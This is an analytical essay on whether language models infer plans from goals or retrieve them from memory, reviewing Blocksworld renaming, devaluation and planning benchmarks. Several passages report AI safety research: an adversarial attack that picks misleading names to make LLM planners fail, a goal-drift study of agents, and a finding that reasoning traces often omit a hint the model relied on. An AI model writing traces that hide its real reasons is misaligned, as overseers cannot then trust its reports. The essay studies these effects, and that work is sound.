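People who reuse a remembered plan often did the inference earlier, when they first worked the plan out, and they can return to their reasons if something changes. For a language model, the people who wrote the training text may have done the inference instead. The model would then be like Carbonell's programmer who has only the finished code, except that the training text also contains many explanations, so the model could have learned reasons along with steps.

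Weber, Rauch and Amin, in *Decision Making in LLMs*, looked for such reasons in six models released in 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. They asked for help with faulty cars, aches and pains, broken computers and hiring, and then asked, "How will these steps solve my problem?" Most of the models largely repeated their first answer. GPT-4.1 repeated itself least, and even the repetitive answers connected the steps to the problem to some extent. The study measured repetition by comparing three-letter sequences, which is a crude guide to understanding. Also, because the question came after the advice, a good answer shows that a model can explain how the steps would solve the problem, but not that it chose them for that reason.

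Reciting a plan and filling in a template are alternatives to means-end inference, because either could produce a correct plan without the planner relating its steps to the goal. Repairing a remembered plan by checking what each step is for is a form of means-end inference. The table-first recipe counts as template filling if the planner merely follows it, but as means-end inference if the planner adopts it because of what it achieves and would drop it if the table were full.

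## What behaviour would tell means-end inference apart from plan retrieval?

An experimenter can give a planner a full table to see whether it drops the table-first recipe. But a planner could pass that test, or any other fixed set of tests, from memory. For example, three blocks can be arranged in only thirteen ways: all on the table, a stack of two beside a single block (six ways), or a stack of three (six more). Pairing each arrangement with each of the other twelve as a goal gives 156 problems. A planner that had memorised a plan for each problem could solve them all without inferring anything.

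The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), made the same point about conversation. He imagined a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block concludes that no behaviour, actual or potential, guarantees intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces the behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whoever is right about intelligence, Block's point holds for means-end inference, because such inference requires the link from means to end to cause the choice, and two systems can make the same choices from different causes.

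Blockhead could not be built in practice. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that storing one response for each possible 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would take 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Plans also become too numerous for a table: ten blocks have 58,941,091 arrangements, and so about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ pairs of start and goal. A table also can't answer questions beyond its entries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and can't supply 13 × 12. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literal Blockheads, because they write text that was not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. The sceptic's other hypothesis, that models interpolate between training examples, remains open.

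On that hypothesis, a model's wrong answers should often be right answers to a more familiar problem. A model that infers its plans will also make mistakes, but they should follow from something it misread or miscalculated. The strength of any result E depends on the ratio

P(E | inference) ÷ P(E | retrieval).

Means-end inference and plan retrieval are about equally likely to produce a correct plan for a famous problem, so a useful test is one where the two hypotheses predict different behaviour.

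### Renaming

The renaming test changes the names in a problem but not its structure. A classical planner needs only the preconditions and effects, so it can solve a Blocksworld problem equally well whether an action is called "stack" or "feast". A model that retrieves plans by their wording should do much worse after the renaming, as GPT-4 did.

Failure can have another cause, though. People are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in green, even though they can see the colour. A model that has to treat "feast" as stacking may likewise have to suppress the word's usual meaning at every step. Random strings avoid this problem, but they are hard to keep track of over a long plan. Testing with both helps, because if the usual meanings interfere, the model should do worse with misleading names than with random ones.

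Success on disguised Blocksworld can also mislead, because the model may translate the names back and retrieve a plan. If researchers have published the disguised version, the model may also have trained on it. Fresh names help with the training problem, but only a domain that never had a familiar version prevents the translation.

### Changing the goal or the rules

If the blocks start in the same positions but the goal changes to A on C and C on B, the planner should produce the four-step plan instead of the six-step one. If it still builds the well-known original stack, it is probably retrieving a memorized plan. Building the new stack shows that the goal affected the planner's choice, but not that the planner represented what its moves achieve, because the table-first recipe also works for new goals.

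When the goal changes during a long task, the model may lose track of it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that had to state their goal after interactions, the longest of which exceeded 140,000 tokens. The longer the agents had spent on an instrumental phase of the task, the further their stated goal had moved from the one in their instructions. Their stated goals generally matched their actions. It is therefore worth asking a model for its goal before concluding that the goal doesn't control its plan.

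Changing a precondition tests the link itself. Adding one, as the wiping rule does, can make a memorised plan invalid, and a plan validator will catch the error. Removing one is harder to score, because every plan that worked before still works. Suppose C is on A, B is beside them, and the goal is A on B with C on A. Under the usual rules this takes six steps: unstack C, put it down, pick up A, stack it on B, pick up C, and stack it on A. If "pick up" no longer requires a clear block, the plan needs only two steps: pick up A with C still on top, and stack it on B. A planner that outputs the memorised six-step plan would still pass validation, so the experimenter has to ask for the shortest plan.

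Animal researchers weaken the link in another way. An action makes a difference to an outcome to the extent that

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

is above zero. Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, describe rats that learned two actions, one for sucrose and one for food pellets. The experimenters then supplied one of these rewards whether or not the rat acted, which brought ΔP for that action down to zero. The rats did less of that action in particular. A version for language models could mention that somebody else will put B on C in any case. A planner that tracks what each step contributes should leave out the steps that serve only that purpose.

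New rules can reveal the plan through their wording. "Wipe each block before you stack anything on it" states the required step outright. If the rules instead list "wiped" as a precondition of stacking, and separately describe an action that makes a block wiped, the model has to connect the two itself. If it fails, it may only have overlooked a line, which the experimenter can check by asking it to restate the rules. Everyday problems leave most preconditions unstated, so failures on them may also come from missing knowledge.

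An invented action provides a stronger test, because no stored plan can contain it. For example, a new action called "zib" could turn a stack of two blocks upside down. If C is on A and the goal is to have A on C, zibbing takes one step where the ordinary actions take four. A model might use zib just because the prompt mentions it, since puzzles rarely describe unnecessary tools. The experimenter should therefore also try a version in which zibbing only paints the blocks. A planner that infers would ignore it there. The test is harder still if the new action produces a condition that another action needs, because the model then can't succeed by matching the wording of the effect to that of the goal.

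### Taking away the value of the outcome

The devaluation test makes the result of an action unwanted without changing the action or the result itself. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the others an aversion to the free food. In a test where pressing produced nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Withholding the food was essential, because a rat that could press and taste the result might have learned to stop by trial and error. The comparison between the groups rules out the possibility that an aversion to any food reduces pressing.

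López, Soto and Bura (2016) note the suggestion that long training turns pressing into a habit that devaluation doesn't affect, but they also cite a study that contradicts this.

Experimenters can devalue an outcome for people without making them ill. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task in which participants learn what they get by tilting a vending machine left or right. The experimenters then tell them that one of the two outcomes is now worth fewer credits, and let them tilt the machine without showing what comes out. This test would transfer easily to a language model with two tools. The experimenter would tell the model that one tool's product is now worthless, then ask it to choose a tool without showing it any results. As with the rats, the test needs a control in which the experimenter devalues something that neither tool makes, in case the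 model avoids anything mentioned near a negative word.

Plans with several steps complicate the test. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Immediately after tasting the sugar, half the rats got an injection that made them ill. The rest got it six hours later. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as much. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness cut back on the first action too.

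Balleine and colleagues infer that the action nearest the reward responds to a Pavlovian process, while earlier actions depend on the value the animal has experienced. If so, a rat that keeps performing the first action may know where that action leads but not yet have discovered that sugar now disgusts it. The drop in the second action may not reflect means-end inference.

Language models get the outcome's new value from the prompt, so they don't need to taste anything. Experimenters should still check the whole plan, because a model that prepares for the final step but then skips it has not connected the preparations to the outcome.

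A weak devaluation can also produce a false negative. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* discusses smokers who kept working for tobacco after smoking a cigarette and suggests they knew their craving would return. A model that finishes a job after being told that the product is worthless may similarly be pursuing another goal, such as doing what the user first asked.

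### The useless key

Another way to detect plan retrieval is to offer an object that usually helps but here does nothing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model run at low reasoning effort. The model received a grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. In 100 trials a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In another 100 there was no door and the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt competed with an association from training, because keys so often mean progress in games.

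The perfect score is weak evidence of means-end inference, because the prompt explained that keys open doors and instructed the model to get the key first if a door blocked its path. The model didn't have to work out that it needed a key. The fall from 100% to 17% is better evidence, because a fixed habit of collecting keys would have kept the rate high. The choice therefore depended heavily on whether there was a door to open. Some of the remaining 17% may be accidental, since a wrong move will sometimes head towards the key.

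In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of trials. Taking it didn't make the route longer, but the model reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without the key (71.4% vs. 75.5%).

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether performance depended on particular layouts, using grids without keys. They rotated each grid by 90 degrees, reflected it, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. All four changes preserve grid size, wall density and the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference in success or in the share of moves that lay on a shortest route, and the effects were small. This counts against reliance on a memorised layout or a general preference for a direction, such as right. The share of moves on a shortest route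 did fall as the grids became harder, from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids.

They then trained probes on the model's activations. A probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares from activations just before the model began to reason. Its estimate of the goal's position was, on average, less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map recovered by the probe, so many mistakes may have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from ignoring the goal.

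Another probe tried to decode the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The map of the grid became harder to recover after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%.

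These findings don't bear on the key, because the probes had no category for keys or doors and Arghal and colleagues trained them on grids with a single goal. It is also unclear whether the model used the map. In a causal intervention, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer always changed it, but that alters too much to isolate what the model relied on.

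### Does effort grow with the search?

A planner that searches should work harder when a problem has more dead ends. A planner that retrieves should have trouble with strange problems, even if they are easy. Researchers can count the tokens in a reasoning model's trace and fit something like

tokens = *a* + *b* × search required + *c* × unfamiliarity.

Search predicts that *b* is clearly above zero, and retrieval predicts that *c* accounts for most of the variation. To estimate them separately, the experimenter needs some problems that are unfamiliar but easy and others that are familiar but hard.

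Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small network from scratch on 500,000 mazes, together with the written-out steps, or traces, of A*, a standard search algorithm. The network solved 80% of new mazes of the same type, and the length of its traces roughly tracked the length of A*'s. On grids with no walls, it solved 5 out of 100 and sometimes kept writing until it reached its length limit. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.02 between trace length and difficulty on one unfamiliar type of maze. Familiarity with the type of maze clearly mattered more than search for this network. But it was not a language model, and it had learned to imitate search traces, so its results may not carry over to models trained on far more varied problems.

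*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares how many tokens language models wrote with how long people took on the same problems. The two rose together, even after the researchers controlled for question length. But people also slow down on unfamiliar problems, so this correlation doesn't show whether the extra effort reflects search or unfamiliarity. Token count is also a coarse measure of computation, according to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), which tested two GPT-OSS models.

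Low effort isn't evidence of retrieval either. A planner that understands a problem well may see what to do with hardly any search.

### Inability and lack of effort

A model may fail because it can't carry out part of a task, even though the goal guides its choices. Arghal and colleagues had planned to hide parts of their grids, but GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and went back to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking also headed for known dead ends. In that setting, poor memory for past moves could mask any means-end inference.

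Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from its use. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 18 cm, and the model builds 17 cm, it scores two-thirds because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choice. Everitt and colleagues estimated these abilities by testing each part of a task alone. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a version of Blocksworld where height measurements were noisy and a model could repeat them without limit.

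Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead without doing so. It had stated how the means served the end, but did not act accordingly. Encouragement in the prompt helped Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but it still performed below what its abilities allowed.

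Everitt and colleagues note that models may also have learned to keep their answers short, in which case skipping measurements could serve that competing goal. They add that a low score could reflect weak planning if a model didn't see how the parts fit together, though the models' written reasoning nearly always had the right approach. A high score doesn't establish means-end inference, because a model with a well-trained habit of measuring everything five times would do well without representing what the measurements were for.

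A planner may pass any of these tests because a familiar pattern happens to fit. Heyes and Dickinson, who proposed behavioural criteria for crediting animals with beliefs and desires, accept that nobody can test a single such claim in isolation. Passing several tests on fresh problems is much stronger evidence than passing one many times, because a sceptic must then explain the results by a stored pattern that still works with new names, stops pursuing unwanted outcomes and handles invented actions. The more flexible that pattern is, the harder it is to distinguish from a representation of what actions achieve.

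Behaviour bears most directly on whether the choice changes when it should, and only indirectly on what a model represents.

| Test | End represented apart from the situation | Link represented | Link causes the choice | Choice changes with the end or the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names, or a rotated grid | No evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Checks that the choice stays the same when neither changes |
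| New goal, same situation | Good evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Tests the end |
| Precondition added or removed | No evidence | Good evidence | Good evidence | Tests the link |
| Action with invented effects | Weak evidence | Good evidence | Good evidence | Tests the link, if the effects vary |
| Outcome loses its value | Good evidence | Good evidence | Some evidence | Tests the end |
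| Useless object that usually helps | No evidence | Some evidence | Good evidence | Tests the link |
| Effort against search required | No evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Not tested |

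## Can language models solve classical planning problems, and does renaming everything defeat them?

The best language models now solve large classical planning problems. Replacing every name in a problem still lowers their scores but no longer defeats them. In 2023, the same change reduced GPT-4's score almost to zero, which researchers took as strong evidence that GPT-4 retrieved its plans from memory.

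### GPT-4 and Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench, a set of tests that Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, along with renamed versions of the same problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking one becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings as names. The idea comes from Drew McDermott, who put renamed domains into the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs could plan in any domain.

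In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the rules and a problem in English, with no worked example. It solved 210 of the 600 problems with the usual names, 1 with the misleading names and none with random strings in place of names. Adding a worked example raised the last two scores only to 26 and 12. The researchers also gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan.

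Because renaming doesn't change the rules, the researchers concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching. Other results supported this. InstructGPT-3, an older model, failed many problems it had previously solved when the researchers changed the worked example. Some PlanBench problems only reorder the worked example's goal, so a model can solve them by repeating the example's plan. GPT-4 solved more of these problems than new ones (461 of 600, compared with 206), but it still failed almost a quarter of them.

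GPT-4's errors are more direct evidence about means-end inference. The researchers rechecked its Blocksworld plans under rules that made every action possible at any time and let no action undo another's effects. A plan for putting A on B then works as long as it stacks A on B at some point. About 39% of the plans still failed, so GPT-4 often left out an action that directly achieved part of the goal.

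The clearest sign of retrieval comes from a model with special training in planning. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that this model solved no renamed Blocksworld problems and kept writing actions from the more familiar original version, which the renamed rules did not contain. The retrieval hypothesis predicts this kind of error.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested whether GPT-4 failed only because it couldn't work out what the strange names stood for. They put a translation of the names in the prompt, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. It might have had trouble applying the translation at every step, but retrieval looks like the better explanation for GPT-4. The 78% human score doesn't show how much renaming should hurt a good planner, because the participants saw only the usual names.

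### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had run it on the same 600 problems. It solved 587 under the usual names. The best of the earlier models they list, LLaMA 3.1 405B, had solved 376. Under the misleading names, o1-preview solved 317 (53%), while no earlier model had reached 5%.

The misleading names were already public, so o1-preview might have been trained on them. The researchers made a new version that used random strings as names, and the model solved 224 of those problems. It did worse on these than on the problems with misleading names, so the everyday meanings of words such as "feast" were probably not the main obstacle. But the random-string prompts also used PDDL instead of English, so the difference may not be due to the names alone.

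Kambhampati's group had called earlier models approximate retrievers, but these results led it to write that o1 seemed to be trained as "an approximate reasoner". On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview also used more reasoning tokens on problems whose shortest plan was longer. Search would produce that pattern, although longer plans also take more text to work through.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added a second domain, Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. The model, o1-preview, solved 94% of 200 Logistics problems under the usual names and 52% after renaming. The researchers also tested it on 110 larger Blocksworld problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. It solved only 23.6% of these with the usual names, so the extra size lowered its score more than renaming had.

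o1-preview also had trouble with impossible goals. The researchers took 100 of the small problems and added a requirement that conflicted with the rest of the goal. Aristotle's deliberator drops a project on finding that it can't be done, but o1-preview recognised only 27% of these goals as impossible. It wrote a full plan for 54% and returned an empty plan for the rest. When the names were random, it recognised 16% of the impossible goals and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

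Running o1-preview on a hundred problems cost $42.12, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

Training models to reason helped more in some domains than in others. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) compared nine models on 93 competition problems from five domains, with nothing renamed. The full o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode each solved 63.4% of the problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking mode solved 58.1%. Models without reasoning training did well in a domain about lifts, which Goebel and Zips suspect was in the training data, and every model had trouble with mixing drinks and tidying a house.

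### Do reasoning models collapse on long puzzles?

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued that reasoning models have a hard limit. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing and a version of Blocksworld. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, usually on 25 samples at each size.

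On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning training did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size neither kind solved any. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left, whereas a model that was searching would be expected to write more as the puzzles grew.

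Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that many of the failures came from flaws in the tests. In the river crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the test counted every answer as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. The criticism is right, but it can't explain the failures that Shojaee and colleagues found with only three pairs, where a solution exists.

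Lawsen's other main objection concerns length. Moving *n* disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes at least

2ⁿ − 1 moves.

At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. However, most models collapsed before nine disks, where a solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early by choice. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

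A longer solution is also more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, it gets all *T* tokens right with probability *pᵀ*. Writing out the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens. With *p* = 0.9999 the model would succeed 77% of the time, but with *p* = 0.999 it would succeed only 8% of the time. A model could therefore have a correct method for solving the puzzle and still fail most attempts to write the solution out.

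Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. This shows that requiring models to write out a long list of moves had hidden some of what they could do. The result is weak evidence of means-end inference, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model could recall.

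Apple's more relevant finding is that giving the models an explicit algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help them. This suggests that at least part of their difficulty was in carrying out a long plan, rather than in working out which moves would serve the goal. The puzzle is also a poor test of means-end inference because a fixed rule determines every move.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro against the classical planners

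Some later models can write much longer plans, though for problems other than Apple's puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues report that several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and that GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for a problem about a lift.

The study, which appeared in 2025 and was revised in 2026, used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers generated 45 new problems in each domain, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen them in training. The problems were much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt at each problem, and the validator VAL checked the plans. Each classical planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

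With the usual names, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161, GPT-5 205, Gemini 3 Pro 233 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245. Among the classical planners, LAMA solved 204, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234.

The researchers then replaced every action, property and object name with a random string. The number of problems GPT-4.1 solved fell to zero, as GPT-4's had in 2023. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3 Pro from 233 to 203. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by only 14 to 231, three fewer than Scorpion Maidu.

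| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro: usual names / renamed | GPT-5: usual names / renamed | Did Gemini 3.1 Pro recognise the renamed domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rebuild stacks | 29 | 34 / 31 | 21 / 12 | Yes |
| Floortile: paint a floor pattern | 21 | 25 / 18 | 10 / 3 | Yes |
| Sokoban: push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 7 | Yes |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 21 | Yes |
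| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 / 40 | 38 / 33 | No |
| Miconic: carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 36 / 35 | 35 / 28 | No |
| Rovers: collect samples and images | 31 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 10 | No |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 38 | No |
| Total | 234 | 245 / 231 | 205 / 152 | |

Gemini's lead over the classical planner varies by domain. It solved 21 more problems than the planner in Childsnack and 15 more in Spanner, but 15 fewer in Rovers and 9 fewer in Miconic. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. Differences of a few problems in one domain mean little, because each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more Transport problems after renaming than before, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld problems with renaming and 35 without.

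### The leak

The random strings did not always hide the domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it consistently recognised four of the renamed domains from their structure. In Sokoban, for example, it identified the rules as pushing boxes around a grid. It could then have translated the strings back, so success in these domains doesn't rule out retrieval.

The researchers never saw the model identify the other four domains. It lost seven problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four. Being able to name the domain therefore seems to have made little difference. If recognition were keeping the scores up, the model should have lost far more problems in the domains it didn't recognise.

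GPT-5, by contrast, lost more in the four domains that Gemini recognised, where it fell from 73 problems solved to 43, than in the other four, where it fell from 132 to 109. Corrêa and colleagues could not check its traces for the same leak, so GPT-5 may not have recognised the same domains. Still, any hidden recognition of Blocksworld and similar domains clearly didn't prevent the drop.

The four unrecognised domains are the best evidence here that a language model can plan from the rules. If random strings replace "served" and "boarded" in the lift problem, a model working backwards from the goal of serving a passenger must find an action whose effects include the first string, see that this action requires the second, and then find an action that produces the second. It can't rely on the meanings of the words. A model that searched forwards instead would also have to use the rules.

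A sceptic can reply that a model may solve a renamed problem by applying a learned pattern common to many planning problems, such as fetching something, carrying it somewhere and releasing it. But the model would still have to work out which unfamiliar string plays which part from the preconditions and effects alone, so it would not simply be recalling a plan by its wording.

Blocksworld is weaker evidence, both because of the leak and because Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the table-first recipe there. With hundreds of blocks, that recipe requires long and careful execution but almost no search. Sokoban has no such recipe, because the agent can push boxes but never pull them, so a careless push can be impossible to undo. Gemini solved only 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

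Gemini 3.1 Pro also used far more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems, although they required the same search, so some of those tokens went toward handling the new names. The classical planners run on one processor core and usually finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. This difference in computing resources isn't evidence about whether a model infers its plans, but it is a good reason to use a classical planner when the problem is already in PDDL.

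*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the drops under renaming confirm that recent progress comes from exploiting world knowledge, not from symbolic search. That is plausible for DeepSeek-R1, which lost 41% of its successes, but it poorly explains the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost under 6%. If most of Gemini's plans had come from world knowledge that depended on the names, renaming should have eliminated most of its successes.

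Even an older model without reasoning training can keep some of its planning ability when names are replaced. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time with a larger share of the action and property names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 27 with the usual names, 25 with a quarter replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all. With so few problems, only the overall fall is reliable. The problems were also easy, since a simple search could solve each in at most 12 steps. Still, Qwen solved 40% of them with all those names replaced, so renaming did not defeat it as it had defeated GPT-4.

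### Names chosen to mislead

Random strings remove the help that names give, but they don't push a model towards a wrong answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, tested names chosen to make models fail. The three small tasks were walking to an object in a grid, fetching a key to unlock a door, and Blocksworld. The main models, both from 2025, were a version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The table gives the share of problems each model solved when it wrote a whole plan in one attempt.

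| Task | R1: usual names | R1: random words | R1: chosen names | o4-mini: usual names | o4-mini: random words | o4-mini: chosen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to an object | 97% | 94% | 29% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 14% | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The chosen names cut o4-mini's success at unlocking doors by 77 percentage points. Obadinma and Zhu's headline result is falls of over 70%, but falls that large occurred only for some combinations of task and method. In Blocksworld, random English words had already lowered o4-mini's success to 44%, and the chosen names lowered it by only four more points.

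Feedback helped in some tasks. When R1 took one action at a time and saw the result, it still reached the object in 92% of trials under the chosen names. A model that sees results as it goes can correct a mistaken idea of what an action does, but one that writes the whole plan at once has to understand the actions from their description alone.

In a separate test, Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to work out what each strange name meant from the task description. When the task was to walk to an object, R1 recovered most of the meanings, and did so about as well for names that had caused it to fail as for names that hadn't. When the researchers rewrote the problems using R1's translations, it solved most of them. They found broadly the same with o4-mini and in Blocksworld, although the models recovered somewhat fewer of the meanings there.

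R1's failure differs from that of GPT-4, which had failed even with a translation in its prompt. R1 could work out what the actions did and could plan once the problem was in ordinary words, but it didn't reliably do both together. A sceptic will say that R1 needed familiar words because its plans depend on familiar text. On a more favourable view, R1 can infer plans, but the usual meanings of the chosen names interfere with its planning.

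Under either reading, R1 fell short of one of the four conditions on these problems. It could recover the link from means to end when asked, but the link often did not control the plan. R1 may also have worked out the meanings only when asked, not while it was planning.

Obadinma and Zhu counted words such as "wait", which often mark a correction, in R1's traces for the task of walking to an object. R1 used about 34 of them per trace with chosen names that rarely made it fail, and about 4 with chosen names that usually did. In the latter case, R1 may have stopped checking its work, or the names may have made a bad plan look fine.

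Obadinma and Zhu did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro, so we can't infer from its success with random strings how it would handle names like these. Searching for the worst names is also a much harsher test than replacing names at random. It can reveal a weakness, but not how often that weakness matters in ordinary use.

### What does sensitivity to names show?

A large drop in success after renaming shows that something besides the preconditions and effects influenced the plans, but not that the model remembered a plan. Names can also help a planner that infers. Someone who reads "unstack" can guess that it reverses "stack", and can look for a use for it sooner than someone who reads "feast". In a problem with thousands of possible actions, that could save a lot of search. Without such clues, the planner would be slower and less accurate, but it would still be inferring.

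Retrieval is still the best explanation for GPT-4's results. It left out actions that the goal directly required, it did much better when it could copy, and a translation barely helped. The case against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 is weaker. They solved many fewer problems when random strings replaced the names, but they still solved many, and a plan remembered by its wording would have been useless there. The same model may well work from the rules on some problems and fall back on familiar words on others.

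A small drop in performance after renaming is strong evidence against retrieval by wording, but it doesn't rule out a general recipe, which would work just as well under new names. Renaming also can't show whether a model would change its plan if the rules changed. A better test would take one of the renamed domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't recognise and add a new precondition to one of its actions.

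## Does the inference take place in the text that reasoning models write?

A reasoning model working on the three-block problem might write, "To stack A on B, I first need A clear, so C has to come off." This sentence states an end, a means and the link between them. If the model then unstacks C because of what it wrote, part of the inference took place in the text. But the model might have unstacked C anyway, in which case the sentence was only commentary.

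It is easy to confuse three claims about a trace like this.

| Claim | How to test it on the sentence about C |
|---|---|
| The trace is causally needed | Delete the sentence or replace it with dots, and see whether the plan gets worse |
| The meaning of the trace matters | Make the sentence say that C can stay where it is, and see whether the plan changes to match |
| The trace reports the process faithfully | Find out what led the model to unstack C, and compare that with the sentence |

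Means-end inference in general requires none of these, because a model could do it entirely in its activations. The inference takes place in the text only if what the text represents about means and ends affects the choice. The text can do this without being a faithful report. Someone who works out a route on paper may leave out the real reason for the trip, but the notes still determine which way he goes. Reasoning models leave things out too. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models that relied on a hint in the prompt often mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

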